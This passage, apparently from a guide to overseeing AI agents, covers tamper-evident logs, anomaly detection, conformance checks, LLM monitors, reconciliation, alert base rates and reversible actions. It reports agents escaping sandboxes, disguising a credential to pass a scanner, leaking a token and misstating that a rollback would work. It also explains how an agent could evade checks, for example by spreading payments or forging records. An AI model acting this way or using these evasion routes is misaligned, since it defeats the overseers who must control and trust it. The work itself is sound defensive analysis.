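The last row makes tampering detectable. If *e*ᵢ is the content of entry *i* and *H* is a function that computes hashes, each entry's hash is

*h*ᵢ = *H*(*e*ᵢ, *h*ᵢ₋₁).

Changing entry 12 changes its hash, so the hash no longer matches the one used in entry 13. An agent that could rewrite the entire log could recompute every hash, so the company should regularly copy the latest hash to a server the agent can't reach. The log must also handle several agents writing at once, which Jing's first version did not do.

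Even with a complete log, a reader can overestimate what a person approved. NIST warns that approvals given by reflex no longer provide the accountability the company wanted. Infosecurity Magazine suggests testing the whole record by choosing one consequential action an agent took last week and trying to explain it using only existing records.

### Comparing an agent with its past

Anomaly detection looks for departures from usual behaviour. Its inputs are measurements from the log, such as the number of payments each day. A simple version compares today's count *x* with the past average *μ*, using the standard deviation *σ*, a measure of how much the count normally varies:

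*z* = (*x* − *μ*) / *σ*.

The detector raises an alert if *z* exceeds a threshold, often 3. Suppose the accounts-payable agent averages 40 payments a day with a standard deviation of 8. Sixty extra payments in one day bring the count to 100, so *z* = 60/8 = 7.5 and the detector raises an alert. If the agent spreads them over 20 days, three a day, *z* is only 3/8 = 0.375. A count of payments to accounts less than a month old would be more revealing, because three such payments in a day might be very unusual.

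Comparing an agent's behaviour with its usual baseline can flag proper activity, such as a rush of payments at the end of the year, and miss unapproved activity. If an agent has overpaid one supplier since its first day, for example, the overpayment is part of its baseline. A new agent has no baseline, and replacing an agent's model can make its old baseline misleading. Saul (2026), who runs the incident response team for AWS customers, advises companies to work out before an incident where a compromise could hide behind normal behaviour.

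In AISI's hacking exercise, unusual network traffic led to the discovery, but only after about three days. One success isn't enough to estimate a detection rate, and the monitoring might have missed an agent that used an ordinary connection.

### Checking the log against the procedure

Conformance checking compares the log with a process model, which sets out the permitted steps and their order. The method doesn't need a history of normal behaviour. For each case, such as one invoice, software finds the fewest steps it would have to add or remove to make the log fit the model.

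Suppose the model for a new supplier's first invoice has five steps: add the supplier, confirm its bank details, enter the invoice, record the delivery and pay. The log has only three: add the supplier, enter the invoice and pay. Two steps are missing. One common way to score the fit divides the number of differences by the worst possible number, which is all the steps in the log plus all those in the model:

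1 − 2 / (3 + 5) = 0.75.

The two missing steps are the ones that would have stopped the fraud, but the score is still 0.75, which sounds tolerable. The company should therefore base its alerts on which step is missing and treat the score as secondary.

The method can also catch failures that no check before an action could block, such as a change of bank details that nobody followed up with a phone call by the end of the day.

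What the check can miss depends partly on how a case is defined. If each invoice is its own case, sixty invoices with complete paperwork get sixty perfect scores, and the results don't show the total. Grouping the log by supplier would show it. The agent can also get a perfect score by writing the delivery records itself. If the log omits steps that did happen, the check raises false alarms, as Kekatos and colleagues found with recordings that contained no approvals.

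### Reviewing the whole sequence

A language model can read an agent's actions so far and judge where the run is heading, even if nobody has written a procedure for the task. OpenAI built such a monitor in 2026, after its long-running model disguised a credential to get it past a scanner. The monitor checks the sequence of actions for signs that the agent is bypassing a user's instruction or a safety boundary. It can pause the session and alert the user, who can inspect the work and let it continue if the alarm was false.

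OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of internal cases in which the model had previously misbehaved. The safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged all the misses to be low-severity, but OpenAI gave no detection or false-alarm rates. The model didn't necessarily repeat the same actions in each replay. OpenAI had also built the safeguards in response to incidents like these, so the test is weak evidence about unfamiliar failures.

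By October, OpenAI had a larger system, which it outlined in OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026). It has four layers:

1. Small classifiers look for worrying patterns in the model's internal activity.
2. A reviewing model reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool calls.
3. An investigating agent reads the full history and can run code in an isolated environment to test what happened.
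4. For sensitive work, another automated check compares the agent's transcript with network logs before alerting a person.

The comparison with network logs is valuable because the agent doesn't write those logs. OpenAI replayed the recorded activity from the Hugging Face incident through this system, which raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped and more than 30 hours before they had breached Hugging Face. This result is OpenAI's own reconstruction, with no published independent validation. OpenAI had not switched on its misalignment monitors for those evaluations during the original incident, so better coverage may explain much of the improvement.

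A live case in September is stronger evidence. The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* reports that a model in training found a way onto the internet, monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began investigating three minutes later. RBC-Ukraine's *ИИ может взломать систему изнутри* reports that METR and Redwood Research tested OpenAI's security for three weeks at OpenAI's request and found several vulnerabilities.

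The timing of reviews leaves gaps. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* explains that OpenAI reviews its most advanced training runs and internal coding agents when an agent finishes a turn or condenses its earlier work to save space. A turn can be long, and the company is moving towards reviews at least every 30 minutes. Reviewers also depend on what the agent reveals. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) notes that a model that writes down its intention to cheat is easier to monitor than one that doesn't.

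Review also depends on knowing what the user approved. BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes a test of Anthropic's reviewing model on tasks designed to put authorised and unauthorised targets side by side. The model blocked only 27 of 142 unauthorised actions, a miss rate of 81%, and wrongly blocked 22 of 111 authorised ones (19.8%). Another Anthropic model labelled the actions, and people checked the labels. The test covered judgements on individual actions, but a model reviewing a whole sequence has the same problem if nobody has clearly stated where the approval ends.

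### Matching the result with what was approved

Reconciliation checks the result, so it doesn't require knowing how the agent produced it. Accountants use a version called three-way matching, which compares the purchase order, the delivery record and the invoice. The company pays only if it ordered the goods, they arrived, and the invoice has the right quantity and price.

The sixty invoices would fail at the first comparison if the supplier had never received an order. The other version, in which a genuine supplier sends a bill for $570,000 and the agent pays in instalments, is harder to detect because the order, delivery and invoice might all agree. To catch it, the company would also have to compare the total paid with the total a manager had approved.

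The same method works for anything a company can list. Every night, software could compare the current suppliers, bank details and access rights with the approved ones, and report each difference. For payments, it should use the bank's statement instead of the agent's log, because the statement will include any payment the agent made through a forgotten connection. Reconciliation finds results that have already happened and that nobody approved, so it directly measures part of the gap *E* \ *A*.

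Its main weakness is that it needs a reliable statement of what was approved. An agent that can create purchase orders and delivery records can make all the documents agree. Tolerances also add up. If the company ignores differences of up to 2%, an agent could overpay 1,000 invoices of $9,500 by $190 each, or $190,000 in total, without causing a mismatch.

Some harm also leaves the company's records unchanged. If an agent reads the payroll file and emails it to a stranger, the salaries still match the approved ones. Comparing records with approvals also doesn't help if it happens too late. Knight Capital had the records to catch its unwanted orders, but nobody compared them in time.

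### Why most alerts may be false

Suppose a company's agents complete 1,200 sequences a day, and one in 10,000 is harmful. That is 0.12 harmful sequences a day, or about one every eight days. A detector catches 95% of them and raises false alarms on 1% of the harmless ones. If *p* is the share of sequences that are harmful, *s* is the share of those the detector catches and *f* is its false-alarm rate, the share of alerts that are real is

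*ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*) = 0.000095 / (0.000095 + 0.009999) = 0.94%.

The detector raises about 12 alerts a day, and investigators will dismiss roughly 105 false ones for every real one. Reviewing the alerts at 20 minutes each takes four hours a day. Investigators may well stop reading them carefully, as Anthropic's testers did with permission prompts.

Catching more of the harmful sequences would barely raise the share of alerts that are real, which would be only 0.99% even if the detector caught every harmful sequence. For half the alerts to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.0095%, or roughly one in 10,500 harmless sequences.

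It is easier to restrict the detector to actions that could do serious damage. Suppose 60 of the 1,200 sequences delete data, change bank details or pay a new supplier, and these 60 include 90% of the harmful ones. With the same detector, the numbers become:

| | All 1,200 sequences | The 60 high-consequence sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful sequences a day | 0.12 | 0.108 |
| False alerts a day | 12.0 | 0.6 |
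| Real alerts a day | 0.114 | 0.103 |
| Share of alerts that are real | 0.94% | 14.6% |
| Share of all harmful sequences caught | 95% | 85.5% |

The team now gets about five alerts a week, and one in seven is real, but the detector catches 85.5% of all harmful sequences instead of 95%. The improvement depends on harm being concentrated in the chosen group. If those 60 sequences contained only 5% of the harmful ones, there would be fewer alerts, but still less than 1% of them would be real. The detector might also raise more false alarms on this group, because an honest change of bank details can look much like a fraudulent one.

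A second review of each alert also removes false alarms, but it lets more overreaching actions through. Anthropic's command reviewer has a false-alarm rate of 0.4% because of its second stage. According to the website gu-log (2026), the first stage alone flagged 8.5% of harmless tool calls and missed 6.6% of overreaching actions, while both stages together missed 17% because the second stage dismissed some correct alerts.

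A rate for individual calls can look much better than the rate for sequences. If false alarms occur independently on 0.4% of calls, the chance of at least one in a harmless sequence of 100 calls is

1 − 0.996¹⁰⁰ = 33%.

At that rate, about 400 of the company's 1,200 sequences would raise a false alarm every day. In practice, false alarms probably cluster, which would lower the figure, but a company should still ask for a detector's false-alarm rate on complete tasks.

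Misses are harder to measure. NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI sends a random 5% of the activity that passes its first layer for further review, to find what the classifiers missed. OpenAI has enough traffic for a sample like this to be informative. A company with 1,200 sequences a day would miss 0.006 harmful ones a day with the 95% detector, and a 5% sample would include one of these misses about every nine years. The company would learn more by planting harmful sequences in a test environment and counting how many the detector catches.

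### How much damage fits into the delay

An alert is useful only if somebody or something acts on it. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes the rules OpenAI adopted in August, under which the system should issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a concern. If a critical boundary has likely been breached, staff should then pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covers.

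Pausing when in doubt is a sensible default, but an agent can take many actions in an hour. The table applies three response times to the accounts-payable agent, assuming it pays $9,500 every ten seconds and the account never runs out of money.

| Time until the agent stops | Basis for the time | Money sent |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | OpenAI's detection of the September escape, if a stop had followed at once | $855,000 |
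| 1 hour | The two 30-minute limits in OpenAI's August rules | $3.42 million |
| 3 days | The approximate delay before AISI's monitoring raised an alert | $246 million |

The sixty payments take 10 minutes, so even a response within 15 minutes would come too late. Deleting a database can take a single call. For actions this quick, a company needs either an automatic stop or a delay before the action becomes final.

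A system can stop work automatically when an approval is missing, a match fails or spending reaches a cap. RBC-Ukraine reports that OpenAI's October system can halt affected work in critical cases while people investigate. A company has to decide beforehand how much to stop. Saul recommends writing a decision tree that covers what a team can isolate without breaking live services, and the consequences of doing nothing. With 12 false alarms a day, a company could tolerate pausing a single sequence each time, but not shutting down every agent. OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models for 11 days after the September escape, The Tribune reports, but few companies could regularly stop work for that long.

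Stopping an agent also has to cover work already queued, so Infosecurity Magazine recommends a tested procedure for halting it, revoking its credentials and cancelling whatever is waiting to run.

### Making actions reversible

Delayed settlement gives people time to act by holding a payment before the money leaves. Suppose an agent makes *r* payments an hour of *a* dollars each, the company holds each one for *d* hours, and *T* hours pass between the first bad payment and the moment someone cancels all those still on hold. If the agent keeps paying throughout, the money lost is

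*r* × *a* × max(0, *T* − *d*).

With a 24-hour hold, the company loses nothing if it responds within 24 hours. The sixty payments take ten minutes, so if the company cancels them after 24 hours and five minutes, about half have gone through and it loses roughly $285,000. A few minutes later, all sixty would have gone through. The nightly reconciliation must therefore finish, and somebody must deal with its results, before the hold ends. The hold also makes honest suppliers wait an extra day, and urgent bills need an exception that the agent can't grant itself.

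Making changes in stages limits how many records an error can affect before a check. If an agent has to update 2,000 supplier records, it could prepare the changes in a copy, apply them to 20 live records, wait for a check, then update 200 more and finally the rest. An error that affects every record would damage only 1% of them before the check. Rare errors may not appear in the early stages. If an error affects one record in 500 at random, the chance that it appears in the first 20 is 1 − 0.998²⁰, or about 4%, and in the first 220 about 36%.

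Reversal means a way to undo an action, such as restoring a supplier's old bank details. The company needs to test the method before depending on it, and can't rely on the agent's claim about whether it will work, as Lemkin found with Replit's agent. Restoring an old version can also erase legitimate work done since, so the test should include recovering that work.

Some actions cannot be fully undone. Anthropic lists past incidents in which its agents deleted branches of code and uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster. Anyone with a copy can restore a deleted branch. The owner of a disclosed token can revoke it but cannot make it secret again. A company that wants to reverse a settled payment or recall a sent email depends on the recipient's cooperation. Actions that a company cannot reverse on its own most need a delay or a person's approval beforehand.

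If an agent deletes or alters data, the last resort is a backup it can't reach. PocketOS's cloud provider kept backups beside the live data, where the agent could reach them. Backups should be kept under a separate account, with its credentials stored where the agent can't read them, and the storage should block all deletions for a fixed period.

A company has to keep backups for longer than it takes to notice a problem. If an agent changes bank details and nobody notices for eight weeks, about as long as OpenAI took to find the Medicare breach, a company that keeps backups for 14 days will find the wrong details in every copy.
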